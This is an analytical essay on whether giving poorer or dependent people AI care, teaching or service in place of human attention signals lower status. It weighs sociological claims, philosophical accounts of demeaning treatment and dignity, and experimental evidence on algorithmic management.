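# When receiving care or teaching from a machine signals lowered status

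## What the claim says and where it came from

AI systems and robots now do some of the work of nurses, teachers, therapists and caseworkers. Hospitals, schools and welfare offices that use them have to decide who gets a person and who gets a machine, and the decision can depend on money, age or how much help someone needs. Some critics argue that this causes a harm separate from any fault in the service, because both the people who get the machine and those who look on will take it as a judgement of how much the recipients matter. The technology reporter Nellie Bowles gave the idea a slogan with the title of her 2019 *New York Times* article, *Human Contact Is Now a Luxury Good*, and the sociologist Allison Pugh has since developed it into something closer to a theory.

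Two hypothetical patients, Anne and Beth, have had the same cough for a month. Anne's insurance pays for a doctor, who asks about her symptoms and orders an X-ray. Beth's cheaper plan gives her an AI system in a booth at the same clinic, which asks the same questions and orders the same X-ray. Both women have mild pneumonia, get the right drug and recover, so the two visits are medically equal. But Beth passed Anne in the corridor and knows that the clinic has doctors. She may conclude that people on her plan are not worth fifteen minutes of a doctor's time, or she may just think that the booth saved her from waiting in a queue. Her recovery does not settle whether she has learned something about her own standing and, if so, whether the clinic has wronged her.

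### Terms

AI-delivered service is care, teaching or help that an AI system or robot provides in place of a person. Beth's booth is an example. The term excludes software that decides whether she qualifies for insurance, though writers on the subject often treat the two together. The Nation's *We All Hate AI*, for instance, covers both luxury brands that advertise human artistry and the automated systems used to police public benefits. Michigan used one of those systems to accuse more than 60,000 people of unemployment-insurance fraud over two years, and the state's auditor general later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. That is a more serious harm than anything that happens to Beth, but it comes from a system that rules on people's claims rather than one meant to help them.

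A machine substitutes for a person when it takes their place, and supplements them when it works alongside them. The boundary between the two can shift. In an interview for the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Doctors, beware* (2025), Pugh described a physician treating diabetes whose AI note-taker left out the first 20 minutes or so of a visit, including questions such as whether the patient still lived with a sister. The physician considered those questions part of the medicine. The note-taker was a supplement, because the physician was in the room throughout. But Pugh also predicted that health systems would use any time such tools save to see more patients. If so, the supplement would end up shortening the human part of the visit.

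Status is how far other people respect someone. In *The Significance of Status*, Markus and Ridgeway (2022) follow Max Weber in separating it from wealth, which is having things one can exchange, and from power, which comes from controlling positions in organisations. The three often go together, but Beth could lose status at the clinic without losing any money. A status signal is anything about how others treat a person from which that person, or anyone else, infers the person's status. Stigma is a mark that leads others to look down on someone, or leads that person to feel looked down on or expect to be. A single slight is a status signal but need not leave a stigma.

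A tiered service has two or more levels and sorts people into them by income, insurance, payment or category. In *Artificial intelligence could turn human contact into a prerogative of the wealthy*, Arslanagic-Wakefield gives the example of struggling through a series of robot voices to reach a human at an ordinary bank. She doubts that customers of Coutts, a private bank that asks for £1 million in investable assets, have the same experience. This is a guess, and it shows how readily people infer how the upper tier is treated from how the lower tier is treated.

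### Four complaints

Critics of machine service tend to make four complaints at once, and each would need different evidence and a different remedy.

The simplest complaint is that the service is worse. If Beth's system had missed a tumour that Anne's doctor would have found, Beth would have an ordinary complaint about bad medicine, which a better system would resolve. Another complaint is about distribution. Anne's better insurance gets her a doctor's time, which Beth also wants. Distributing doctors' time differently would resolve this complaint, and it would no longer apply if Beth were just as happy with the machine.

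Whether an encounter is disrespectful depends on the encounter itself, not on how anyone else is treated. Bowles describes a hospital in Fremont, California, where a tablet on a motorised stand rolled into the room of Ernest Quintana, aged 78, and a doctor on a video feed told him that he was dying. A reader can find this appalling without knowing how the hospital broke such news to other patients, and the complaint would be stronger if it had told all of them by tablet.

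Lowered standing differs from the other complaints because it depends on comparison and how people interpret it. Even if the machine works, its manner is faultless and Beth has no special wish for a doctor, she loses standing if she or her neighbours take the choice of booth as a sign of where she ranks. If Anne has to use a booth too, that particular loss disappears. This is the complaint at issue, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. The other three make it easy to accept without separate evidence, since someone angry about a misdiagnosis or a wheeled tablet will readily agree that the poor are being told they do not count.

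### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Human attention is costly, and people know it.
2. Where some people get a person and others get a machine, people read the pattern as a ranking of who deserves attention.
3. Those who get the machine are worse off for being ranked.
4. Institutions should not rank people in this way without strong reason.

Therefore an institution that allots machines by poverty, age or dependence wrongs the recipients, even when the service works.

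Human attention is expensive. Postrel (2020) calculated that round-the-clock care at $11 an hour costs $96,360 a year (8,760 hours), excluding room, board and other medical treatment. When Arslanagic-Wakefield wrote, an hour with a British therapist cost around £60 to £100, while the therapy chatbot Woebot was free. One commenter in *Human contact is now a luxury* (2019), a MetaFilter forum discussion of Bowles's article, argued that paying for someone's one-to-one time will be a luxury in any economy that does not exploit its workers. Raising carers' wages makes their time more expensive, and so a stronger signal of status.

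But a high price alone does not lead Beth to read the booth as a ranking. She also has to think that the doctor is better and that the clinic gave Anne the doctor because Anne deserves it more. Not everyone prefers a person to a machine. The sociologist Sherry Turkle told Bowles that human contact is an odd sort of luxury because "not everyone wants it, unlike other kinds of luxury products," and Pugh's interviewer at the medical colleges' association admitted to loving the self-checkout. Beth might also explain the booth by price, as passengers in economy class do when they see that others have wider seats. Few of them take it as a judgment of their worth. People seem likelier to read the difference as a sign of who deserves more when the institution claims to serve everyone on equal terms, as a public hospital or school does, but experiments are needed to show how they actually read it.

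The harm in the third premise could happen to Beth in two ways. She might feel the ranking herself, or other people might infer that she has lower status and treat her accordingly, which would leave her worse off even if she never thought about it. The sociology of status offers some support for the second possibility. *Why Status Matters for Inequality* describes how differences in money and power become shared beliefs about which groups are "better", and how those beliefs then bring further material advantages to members of the favoured group.

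The second premise, about how people read a pattern, does not establish the fourth, about what institutions do. The manager who bought the booths may have been thinking about the budget and had no opinion of Beth. To conclude that the clinic ranked her, we need a further principle, that an institution is responsible for how people will predictably interpret its arrangements, whatever it meant by them. Philosophers who write about demeaning treatment disagree about this principle.

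The conclusion is also narrower than the slogan, because it is not an objection to machines as such. It does not apply to a clinic that has only booths, since that clinic does not rank its patients against one another, or to one that sorts by symptom and sends simple cases to the machine. And because the conclusion includes the words "without strong reason", an institution can reply that its real choice was between a machine and nobody.

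### From screens to bots

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the pattern before Bowles did, in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book about algorithms that score people for jobs, loans and insurance. O'Neil argued that because such systems are cheap and work in bulk, a fast-food chain will use them, while an exclusive school relies on recommendations and interviews. Time's *This Mathematician Says Big Data Is Causing a 'Silent Financial Crisis'* (2016) quotes the summary: "The privileged… are processed more by people, the masses by machines." O'Neil was writing about judgement and selection, and Bowles extended the contrast to company, teaching and care.

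Bowles's main character is Bill Langlois, a 68-year-old retired machine operator who lives in low-income housing in Lowell, Massachusetts. An animated cat called Sox talks to him from a tablet about baseball, plays his favourite songs and scolds him for drinking soda. He got Sox through Element Care, a non-profit health programme whose patients may have no more than $2,000 in countable assets. Bowles also describes schools near Wichita, Kansas, where software had replaced classes, and a Utah preschool programme that thousands of children followed at home on a laptop. Bowles contrasts these cases with the Waldorf school popular with Silicon Valley parents, and quotes Milton Pedraza, a consultant to luxury firms, on the "luxurification of human engagement". In this account, screens had once been for the rich, who were now paying to get away from them.

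Langlois's case fits a claim about machines imperfectly because people were operating Sox, as Bowles reports and Langlois knew. Workers, mostly in the Philippines and Latin America, watched him through the tablet's camera and typed the cat's replies. The doctor who spoke to Quintana was also human. Langlois lacked a person in the room, or one whose face he could see. He was also delighted with Sox. He wept when he described the cat's arrival, and said it had returned him to his faith. In the first small pilot in Lowell, patients with avatars felt less lonely, went to the emergency room less often and needed fewer nursing visits. The drop in nursing visits could mean that the avatars were successfully supplementing human care or that they were starting to replace it.

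Readers soon objected that Bowles had shown no data for the trend. Apart from Pedraza's research on travel and dining spending, the article relies on individual cases, and it never compares how much human service rich and poor people receive. The education reporter Anya Kamenetz had already made a similar criticism of three earlier Bowles stories about children and screens, in CJR's *What the Times got wrong about kids and phones* (2018). Kamenetz granted that some research links parents' wealth and education to stricter limits on screen time, but found that the stories lacked relevant research and that no parent they quoted banned digital media outright. A spokesman for the newspaper replied that "the approach we took here was anecdotal". On MetaFilter, one commenter objected to the article's logic, saying that a solution that happens to be déclassé "should be considered bad if it is bad".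 The commenter also thought the article had mixed several separate grievances that had little in common except that the rich escaped them.

The available figures do not support the slogan taken literally. Bianchi and Vohs (2016), in *Social Class and Social Worlds*, drew on surveys of 118,026 Americans and found that people with higher household incomes spent less time socialising and more time alone, which is the opposite of what we would expect if human contact of any kind were a luxury. *The AI Gap (2025)*, a survey of online workers in the United States and Britain, found that upper-class respondents used chatbots more often than others did, for coding, data analysis and writing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* treats the lack of a good AI assistant as the disadvantage, and raises the concern that some people will be stuck with an inferior free version. This evidence suggests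 that the rich are not avoiding machines in general. A narrower claim about paid professional attention could still be true, since a lawyer who drafts with a chatbot may still see a human doctor. The four-premise argument does not depend on a trend, because it applies wherever an institution does sort people in this way. Data on the trend would show how many people it affects.

Bowles gave up part of the worry within about a year. Truth on the Market's *There Aren't Luddites in a Quarantine* (2020) reprinted a passage from the first weeks of the coronavirus lockdowns in which she wrote, "Now I have thrown off the shackles of screen-time guilt." She was describing her own habits, but the change fits the argument well enough, because with so many people confined to screens, using one set hardly anyone apart.

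### Pugh's connective labour

Pugh explained what a person gives that a machine does not, which the newspaper article had not done. Her book *The Last Human Job* (2024) draws on around 100 interviews and, according to *The Irreducible Link* (Thomé, 2025), 300 hours of observation in clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. Its central idea is connective labour, which Pugh defined for Eisenberg in *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us* as "seeing the other and having the other feel seen". A teacher does this by noticing that a pupil is discouraged and letting the pupil know they have noticed. Pugh holds that connective labour has value beyond helping people learn or heal. In *An Inequality Of Being Seen*, an essay written during the pandemic, she calls it "an ongoing demonstration of another person's worth".

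Pugh told Eisenberg that there are three possible futures, none of them good. In the triage model, machines take the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a human, as airline phone systems do when callers shout "Agent!" In the inequality model, "low-income people get the bot and wealthy people get the person". In the binary model, machines do the thinking and leave the feeling to humans. Pugh had watched a Silicon Valley school gradually move towards this last model, with "content specialists" who gave brief lessons and "advisers" who met each child once a week.

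Only the inequality model falls squarely under the argument, because only it sorts people by wealth. Someone whom a triage system sends to a machine learns that the problem looked simple. The binary model is a less clear case. Pugh expects that a poorer school would save money by keeping only the "professional feelers", so its pupils would still have an adult in the room but might still conclude that they had been given the cheap version. A person can send the unwelcome message too. Jessica Grose, in a *New York Times* column on Pugh's book that appeared in the Oman Observer as *Human interaction is now a luxury good* (2024), wondered whether dealing with clerks under pressure to hurry, just as much as dealing with malfunctioning robots, makes people feel that institutions do not care about them.

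In the pandemic essay, Pugh writes that whether a human does the job depends partly on "the value ascribed to the population on the receiving end", which is a stronger claim than that poor people happen to get machines. This claim concerns why institutions allot machines as they do, whereas the second premise concerns how people read the result, and either could be true without the other. Her leading example is weak evidence for both. She reports that nearly half of Utah's four-year-olds were in online preschool, and a programme that large can hardly mark its users as the very poorest. She had not softened her view by 2026, when she again predicted, on the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 626*, that machines would do the seeing for less advantaged people while the rich had humans to do it.

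Even if Pugh is right that attention demonstrates a person's worth, it does not follow that a machine denies it. Not being shown that you have worth is different from being shown that you lack it, and Pugh needs the contrast with Anne to get from the first to the second. Pugh's evidence is also stronger on people who give attention than on those who receive it, because she interviewed mainly therapists, doctors and teachers, and only some of the people they served. In one of the essay's stories, a nurse practitioner dressed the wounded feet of a man in a Philadelphia homeless shelter and thought that few people ever looked him in the eye. She told Pugh it was powerful for both of them, but the essay does not include the man's own account.

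## When treating people differently demeans them

According to the fourth premise, institutions should not rank people by who deserves attention unless they have a strong reason. Philosophers who defend similar principles disagree about what makes such ranking wrong. Some think Beth has a complaint only because the clinic gave Anne a doctor. Others think people can miss out on something they deserve even when everyone gets the machine. Sending Anne to a booth too would resolve Beth's complaint on the first view, but on the second it would give Anne a complaint as well.

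### Acts that express inferiority

Drawing distinctions between people is usually harmless. In *It's Not the Thought That Counts* (2005), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gives the example of a minimum driving age, which separates 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds without wronging anyone. Her essay *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014) proposes a test for distinctions that do wrong people. The act must express denigration, and whoever performs it must have power over the people it affects. A passer-by who sneers at Beth only insults her, but a clinic that shows the same contempt can demean her because it controls her treatment.

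Applied to the booth, the argument runs as follows.

1. An institution wrongs people if it has power over them and treats them in a way that expresses that they are inferior.
2. The clinic has power over Beth.
3. By sending patients on cheaper plans to a booth and others to a doctor, the clinic expresses that the patients on cheaper plans are inferior.

Therefore the clinic wrongs Beth.

Beth is ill and her plan may not cover treatment anywhere else, so the clinic does have power over her. It is much harder to show that the booth expresses anything. Hellman's essay is about *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, and Americans at the time could not mistake what a separate school for black children meant. The booth has no such settled meaning. It could express that poor patients matter less, that a cough is a simple problem, or that the insurer is stingy.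 Hellman recognises this difficulty and ends the essay by starting to adapt her account to policies without segregation's clear symbolism.

History can give the booth a meaning. If most people on Beth's plan belonged to a minority that the clinic had once refused to treat, it would be easier to argue that the booth conveyed the same message as that refusal. Without a background like that, the third step depends on how people actually understand the booth.

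### Relating as equals

Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?* attacks luck egalitarianism, the theory that inequalities are unfair when they result from bad luck rather than from choices for which people are responsible, and that the state should compensate the unlucky. Anderson thinks this misses the purpose of equality. Fish and Stark apply her view to hiring algorithms in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022). They quote her as saying that justice should aim "to end oppression, which by definition is socially imposed", and to create a community whose members relate to one another as equals.

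Anderson also objects to the way luck egalitarians would help people. *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth, 2013) recounts her example of a state that sends a letter with each benefit cheque, explaining that the recipient is getting extra money because their talents are unmarketable. In her view, aid on these terms expresses "contemptuous pity", however generous the cheque. The equivalent for Beth would be a notice in the booth explaining that the AI system is for patients who cannot pay for a doctor. Few clinics would put one up, but Beth could work out much the same thing from her plan.

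Firth replies that Anderson confuses a person's value with the market value of their talents. The state can tell a man that nobody will pay for his skills without implying that he is worth little, and the clinic can tell Beth that her plan pays less without implying that she counts for less. This is a fair point about logic, but Beth may still think she counts for less, since she has only the clinic's behaviour to go on.

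The relational view also explains how someone could have a complaint about a service that works. Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, discusses apartheid South Africa, which moved black people to separate territories called Bantustans. Conditions there were terrible, but Branford argues that the segregation would have been wrong even if housing and services had been identical to those of white South Africans, because it took from black people a power over their own lives that white people kept. He also imagines two domes with the same resources, joined by a single passage. The residents of Dome A can come and go, and they decide whether anyone from Dome B may enter. The two groups do not stand as equals, even though nobody in Dome B is poorer as a result.

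Anne and Beth also got equally good treatment, but Anne decides nothing about Beth's care and may not know which plan Beth has. White South Africans, by contrast, decided where black South Africans could live. This difference matters if an institution denies that people are moral equals when it separates them by category and lets one category control what happens to the other. The clinic separates patients by plan, but it does not give patients on one plan control over those on the other, so this argument does not show that it denies their equality.

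The relational complaint is stronger against a government than against a private clinic with two price levels. Branford traces a chain from migrants, through border officials, to the citizens on whose behalf the officials act. We could trace a similar chain from welfare claimants, through the welfare office, to the voters who pay for it. If those voters see human doctors and advisers themselves but support a budget that gives claimants a chatbot, they have used their power to decide how claimants will live.

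### Having to prove one's own failure

Jonathan Wolff is concerned with what people have to do to get help. In a 1998 article, *Fairness, Respect and the Egalitarian Ethos*, he considers someone who is unemployed when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for benefits under a luck egalitarian scheme, this person must show that they are out of work because they lack talent. In a passage that Firth quotes, Wolff says they must "make out a convincing case that one is a failure", and he calls this a shameful revelation. He argues that the state owes this person help, and that a state which shames people while giving them their due does not respect them. He therefore sees reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

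The argument applies when people have to plead for a human. Using a machine does not in itself require them to reveal anything shameful. Suppose that Beth's clinic lets patients skip the booth if they show that they are too confused to use it or cannot read the screen. Beth would then have to prove her incompetence to get what Anne gets by making an appointment. Even if the clinic adopted this rule out of kindness to vulnerable patients, it could still shame them.

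Firth denies that revealing a lack of marketable talent has to be shameful. She thinks shame involves believing that one lacks a quality one needs to have value. In an ideally egalitarian society, nobody would think a person's value depends on marketable talent, so nobody would be ashamed to lack it. But she defends luck egalitarianism only as an ideal, and real welfare offices serve people who have spent their lives in societies where a job confers respect. These people may well be ashamed, even if they would be wrong to think less of themselves.

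Wolff returned to the subject in 2010 and explored less shaming ways to test people, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling. These methods need more attention from skilled staff, and testing is where an agency with a tight budget is most likely to install a machine.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Respecting someone can mean admiring them, as Anne's colleagues might admire her skill at work. In a 1977 article, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished this from recognition respect, which everyone can claim just by being a person. Others show it by giving that fact due weight in how they act. Someone can deny Beth recognition respect even if no one treats Anne better.

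In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) applies Darwall's idea to grave decisions, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment.

1. When a decision could change a person's life, recognition respect requires that someone bear its moral weight. They must endorse the decision as their own and appreciate what it means for that particular person.
2. An AI system cannot bear moral weight.
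3. So if an AI system makes the decision and no human takes it up, the person does not get recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

One reply is that a court could treat defendants as equals by giving every defendant an AI judge. Susienka answers that the court would then treat them all alike while recognising none of them. The argument is therefore non-comparative, because it applies even when no defendant is treated worse than another.

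Susienka's argument also covers less of the subject than it first appears to. It concerns decisions made by people who already have duties to those affected, as doctors do to their patients. An AI tutor that explains fractions decides very little. Prescribing antibiotics is also a less serious decision than sentencing someone to life in prison, although a month-old cough can turn out to be cancer. The argument may not condemn the way Ernest Quintana learned that he was dying, since a human doctor made that judgement and perhaps felt its weight. But Susienka thinks that communicating a decision matters too, so she could object to the use of a video link.

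An AI system judges people by what is likely for others who resemble them. Susienka defends the first step partly by claiming that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. If that were true, the same objection would apply to Anne's doctor, who orders an X-ray because of what month-long coughs usually turn out to be. A better reason for the first step is that a person facing a terrible outcome can reasonably want somebody to have considered it and to take responsibility for it.

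However, many human decisions do not meet this standard. A doctor who approves forty automated recommendations in an afternoon may not bear the weight of any of them. Susienka accepts this, and doubts that human approval of AI decisions is enough. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system they only partly control. The standard may still be right, but it counts against a hurried doctor almost as much as against a booth.

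Susienka uses this argument to derive a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, separate from any legal right to reach a person. She leaves the list of cases to public debate, though she expects it to include decisions about liberty and health. She cites John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq as advocates of such a right, but this describes Tasioulas better, since Huq's 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the case for the right and ends up preferring a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The question between them is why a human decision is valuable. A good enough machine could provide the same value if that value lies in accuracy, fairness and a chance to correct mistakes, but no machine could if part of the value is that one person takes responsibility for another.

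Susienka would let people waive the right and have an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because their country's courts had a history of bias. An institution could then respect the right by keeping a human available, without making everyone see one.

### Respecting oneself

Less obviously, the injury may lie in what users themselves do, as van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025). They begin with an example from Darwall's later work. If a man is standing on Beth's foot, she can simply tell him to move, without appealing to his kindness or to the general good. In doing so, she claims authority over him and treats him as someone who can understand such a claim and make claims on her in return.

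1. People who complain to something, take its advice or confide in it as they would with a moral agent acknowledge that it has authority to make claims on them.
2. To acknowledge this authority in something that cannot acknowledge one's own is to place oneself beneath it.
3. Chatbots cannot acknowledge anyone's authority.
4. So people who treat chatbots in these ways fail to respect themselves.

The authors compare chatbot users to Roman senators in the legend of Incitatus, the horse that Caligula wanted to make consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's "advice" would be humiliated, because the horse could never return the respect they showed it. On this view, plenty of chatbot use is innocent. Someone who asks for a weather forecast or a link to a rebooking page is only issuing a command, as they would to a cash machine. But people who complain want a sincere acknowledgement that something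 went wrong, as well as a refund, and a helpdesk chatbot can only arrange the refund.

The first step is doubtful. People type "please" to a chatbot from habit, and van der Rijt and colleagues agree that thanking a toaster as a joke is harmless. They argue that such behaviour becomes degrading under pressure, as it would if a company required its staff to ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep their lunch cold. The fridge example is persuasive, but a patient who tells a booth that her chest hurts need not be deferring to it. Van der Rijt and colleagues also have doubts about asking a chatbot for the most reliable sources on Middle Eastern politics, because they think the request presupposes judgement that chatbots lack. But someone who asks for those sources may be assuming only that the system is good at the task.

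The argument also assigns blame oddly. If Beth mistakes the booth's questions for concern and thanks it warmly, she has failed in a duty, and the clinic has merely encouraged her. The clinic itself would be at fault if it left her no practical alternative, for instance by hiding its phone number or making her wait hours to reach a person. The argument does help explain why many people mind complaining to a machine more than buying a ticket from one.

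### Three strands of dignity

Susienka and van der Rijt's group both use the word "dignity", which has several meanings. Suzy Killmister's 2020 book *Contours of Dignity* distinguishes three kinds, and *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?* (Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren, 2026) applies them to therapy by AI systems. Personal dignity comes from living up to the standards people set for themselves. A nursing-home resident can lose it if the staff do not help her keep up basic decorum. Social dignity comes from meeting a community's standards, and someone can lose it when embarrassing photographs circulate. Status dignity belongs to people as members of a category, such as queen, patient or human being, and others violate it by not treating them as that category requires.

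A health service might offer a therapy chatbot to a man who has panic attacks and is too ashamed to tell anyone. If his own standards include never showing weakness to other people, the chatbot lets him get help without violating those standards, so his personal dignity benefits.

A man who tells a chatbot about his panic attacks could lose standing at work if his employer found out, however unjust that would be. His social dignity therefore depends on whether the information stays private. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren cite a study of 578 mental health apps, 44 percent of which shared personal health information with third parties.

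Using the chatbot could uphold or undermine the patient's status dignity. He has a claim to treatment without a long wait, which the chatbot provides, but he may also have a claim to a response from someone who can feel for him, which it cannot provide. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren conclude that replacing a human with a machine may be disrespectful where human contact is essential, but adding a machine to human care need not be.

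They also compare the chatbot with a therapist who makes fun of clients after their sessions. The therapist actively disrespects the clients, while the chatbot merely fails to respect them. Pugh's theory did not include this distinction, which here favours the chatbot. We should therefore compare AI systems with the care people actually get from humans, which is sometimes contemptuous.

Killmister's strands of dignity do not settle what the health service should do when a chatbot helps one strand and harms another. The paper anticipates this objection and replies that the analysis still shows designers which choices do some harm. In the man's case, strict confidentiality would protect his social dignity, and the option of contacting a therapist would help his status dignity somewhat. Neither change would remove the benefit to his personal dignity.

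### Five cases

The table applies four of the accounts to five cases. It leaves out Wolff's argument, which applies only if people have to prove something shameful, because the case descriptions don't show whether they do.

| Case | Expressed inferiority | Relating as equals | Moral weight | Self-respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cash machine that everyone uses | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong |
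| Wealthy patients choose an AI clinic | No wrong | No wrong | A loss in grave decisions, but one they may choose | Wrong if they confide in it or take its advice as they would a doctor's |
| Patients assigned to AI by insurance type | Wrong if the assignment marks them as inferior | Wrong if others have used power over them to impose it | Wrong in grave decisions that no human takes up | Wrong if they have to confide in it or complain to it |
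| The same assignment, where the AI is more accurate | Harder to show | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A machine passed off as a person | Wrong if the deception marks some people as inferior | Wrong if the institution treats them as people it need not be honest with | Wrong in grave decisions | Wrong, and users cannot guard against it |

Few people object to cash machines. They make no serious decisions, customers only give them commands, and rich and poor people use the same ones. If an account of demeaning treatment implies that cash machines demean their users, it is too broad.

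The accounts differ more sharply over the wealthy patients. These patients have lost no standing, and people may even admire them for using the latest technology. But on the self-respect argument, their choice does not excuse them. Van der Rijt and colleagues say that chatbot companions can offend against their users' standing even when the users benefit, and that putting one's interests above one's dignity is a typical failure of self-respect. Anyone who finds this verdict absurd has a reason to reject the argument. Even if the verdict is right, it is an objection to chatbots in general and doesn't explain why giving them to the poor would be worse.

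The fourth premise was meant for assignment by insurance, and only the comparative accounts treat the insurance itself as important. On Susienka's view, a clinic that lets a machine make a grave decision alone wrongs rich and poor patients in the same way. The premise therefore has to rest on a comparative account like Hellman's or Anderson's, though the non-comparative arguments can support a separate complaint.

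If the booth is better at finding tumours than the doctor is, then Anne is the one with a complaint about worse medicine, because her insurer is paying extra for a less reliable diagnosis. Beth might still have a complaint about standing, because a clinic can give some patients the more effective service while treating others as more important. Branford's point about identical services also suggests that quality alone does not make people equals. But it is harder to argue that the clinic shows contempt for Beth by giving her its most reliable diagnosis. The fourth premise also allows for strong reasons, and missing fewer tumours is one. The clinic would then have to explain why it does not offer the booth to Anne.

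The four-premise argument doesn't apply to the disguised machine until somebody finds out. Beth cannot read the service as a ranking if she thinks she is talking to a nurse. Yet this is probably the case that most people would find offensive, and much of the offense comes from the ordinary wrong of deceiving her. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren's comparison with the mocking therapist applies here too. A machine that openly lacks feelings only fails to give respect, but the moral agents who run an institution actively disrespect people when they pass the machine off as a caring person.

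### Whether anyone has to mean it or feel it

Hellman would say that the clinic may have wronged Beth even if the manager who bought the booths had no opinion of her. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, remarked that even a dog knows the difference between a kick and a stumble. Readers usually take this to mean that intention makes an act what it is, but Hellman points out that it is also about how the act appears to the dog. In her view, people who insist on intention confuse whether an act was wrong with whether the person who did it is to blame. An employer whose unconscious stereotype distorts his judgement of a female candidate has treated her differently because of her sex, although he didn't mean to. Orchestras hold auditions behind screens because well-meaning directors make the same mistake.

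Intention does seem to matter in some cases. In the early 1970s the US Congress restricted food stamps to households whose members were related, and the legislative record suggested that the aim was to keep out hippies. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1973, and Justice Brennan wrote that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group could not be a legitimate purpose. Hellman asks whether the features of a rule violate norms of fair treatment, whatever its makers wanted. We might think much worse of a clinic manager who chose the booths out of dislike for the poor, but Beth would still be sitting in the same booth because of her plan.

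A model by Fish and Stark shows how people can end up in a low position without anyone wanting it. In their simplified job market, firms offer a candidate low wages because each firm expects the others to do the same. The firms need not dislike the candidate, who may be as skilled as people they treat better. The outcome also satisfies the standard mathematical measures of fairness. Institutions could similarly settle into using machines to care for or teach certain groups because other institutions already do.

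People can also be demeaned without feeling hurt. The law professor Bruce Ackerman reads the *Brown* decision as condemning segregation because it humiliated black children. Hellman objects that segregation also wronged people who defied it and did not feel humiliated. Killmister likewise holds that someone who shares naked pictures of a cognitively impaired woman violates her social dignity, even if she does not care. Both points apply to people with dementia, who may enjoy a robot's company without being able to consider what it implies about them. Bill Langlois's delight with his animated cat is good evidence that he was happier, but it does not settle whether the arrangement respected him.

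Wolff's argument, by contrast, is about shame, so it loses much of its force if claimants feel none. Surveys of how people feel about machine service therefore bear directly on it, and less directly on Hellman's account. If neither the clinic's intentions nor Beth's feelings determine what the booth expresses, then presumably the shared conventions by which people show respect and contempt do. One upset patient does not establish a convention, but if most people understood the booth as a slight, that would be strong evidence that it was one.

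### The case against dignity

Some philosophers think that talk of dignity adds nothing to this discussion. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren quote Ruth Macklin, who in 2003 called dignity "a useless concept" that ethics could drop without losing any content. They also cite Amanda Sharkey, who considers it too vague to be useful, and Bernd Carsten Stahl and colleagues, who note that it has no standard definition. They also cite Remy Debes, who says that "dignity" referred to social rank until the mid-nineteenth century and only later came to mean a worth that everyone shares equally. So people who say that a machine offends their dignity could mean either that it lowers their rank or that it ignores their equal worth.

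Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren answer that we can recognise how people lose dignity without first defining it, as we do with other disputed concepts. This is reasonable, but it does not help when people who appeal to dignity reach opposite conclusions. Susienka would let a defendant who distrusts the courts choose an AI judge. Van der Rijt and colleagues think that even a user who benefits from an AI companion fails to respect himself. Both base their views on dignity and cite Darwall, so we cannot use the concept alone to decide which of them is right.

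We can test Macklin's challenge by describing the five cases without the word "dignity". The disguised machine is wrong mostly because it involves a lie, and the leaky therapy app is wrong because it breaks a confidence. Even without deception, a broken confidence or bad medicine, Beth could still complain that the clinic treats her as someone who matters less than Anne. We can state that complaint in Hellman's terms, again without "dignity", by saying that an institution with power over people should not sort them in a way that expresses that some are inferior, unless it has a strong reason. Macklin may therefore be right that we don't need the word, and still be wrong if she takes the complaint to be empty. Whether the complaint is true of a particular booth, tutor or chatbot depends largely on what people take it to express, which experiments can measure.

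## What people infer from being served by a machine

When the clinic sends Beth to the booth, she might conclude that it thinks her cough is a simple problem, that it is saving money at her expense, or that nobody there is interested in her as an individual. In experiments, people have drawn each of these conclusions about machines. Any of them could lead Beth to think she ranks lower if she knows that the clinic treats Anne differently, but none of them amounts to the second premise, that people read the pattern as a ranking of who deserves attention.

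Many of the studies are label experiments, in which researchers keep the service or message the same and vary only whether participants believe it came from a human or a machine. If people's reactions differ, the quality of the service cannot be the reason.

### Simple work, low status

*Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on what American adults infer when an algorithm, rather than a person, assigns and judges their work. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their plans before collecting data. Participants rated status directly on a scale from 1 to 7. In most of the studies, they did this by estimating how much other people would admire them or look down on them because of the job.

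| Who took part | Situation | Status with a human manager | Status with an algorithm | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 229 full-time workers | An algorithm replaces their present boss | 5.14 | 4.67 | 0.35 |
| 203 adults without full-time jobs | A remote job in data management | 4.69 | 4.21 | 0.45 |
| 203 adults | An imagined job rating social media posts, under a new boss | 4.21 | 3.92 | 0.28 |
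| 802 adults | They or a colleague take a remote data job | 4.09 | 3.69 | 0.33 |
| 202 adults | A real brainstorming task, rated afterwards | 3.63 | 3.17 | 0.33 |

The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. For the study of 802 adults, it follows from the averages and spreads that Jago and colleagues give. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With a d of 0.33, if we picked at random one person with a human manager and one with an algorithmic manager, the one with the human manager would report higher status about 59 times in 100. So an algorithmic manager lowers people's sense of their standing a little, on average, and many people don't feel it at all.

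The individual studies have weaknesses. The full-time workers rated their status under their present boss and then under an imagined algorithm, so they could probably guess what the researchers expected, and they may have been reacting to the loss of a familiar boss. The study about social media posts avoided both problems by giving everyone a new boss, a person for half the participants and an algorithm for the rest, but the difference in status narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053).

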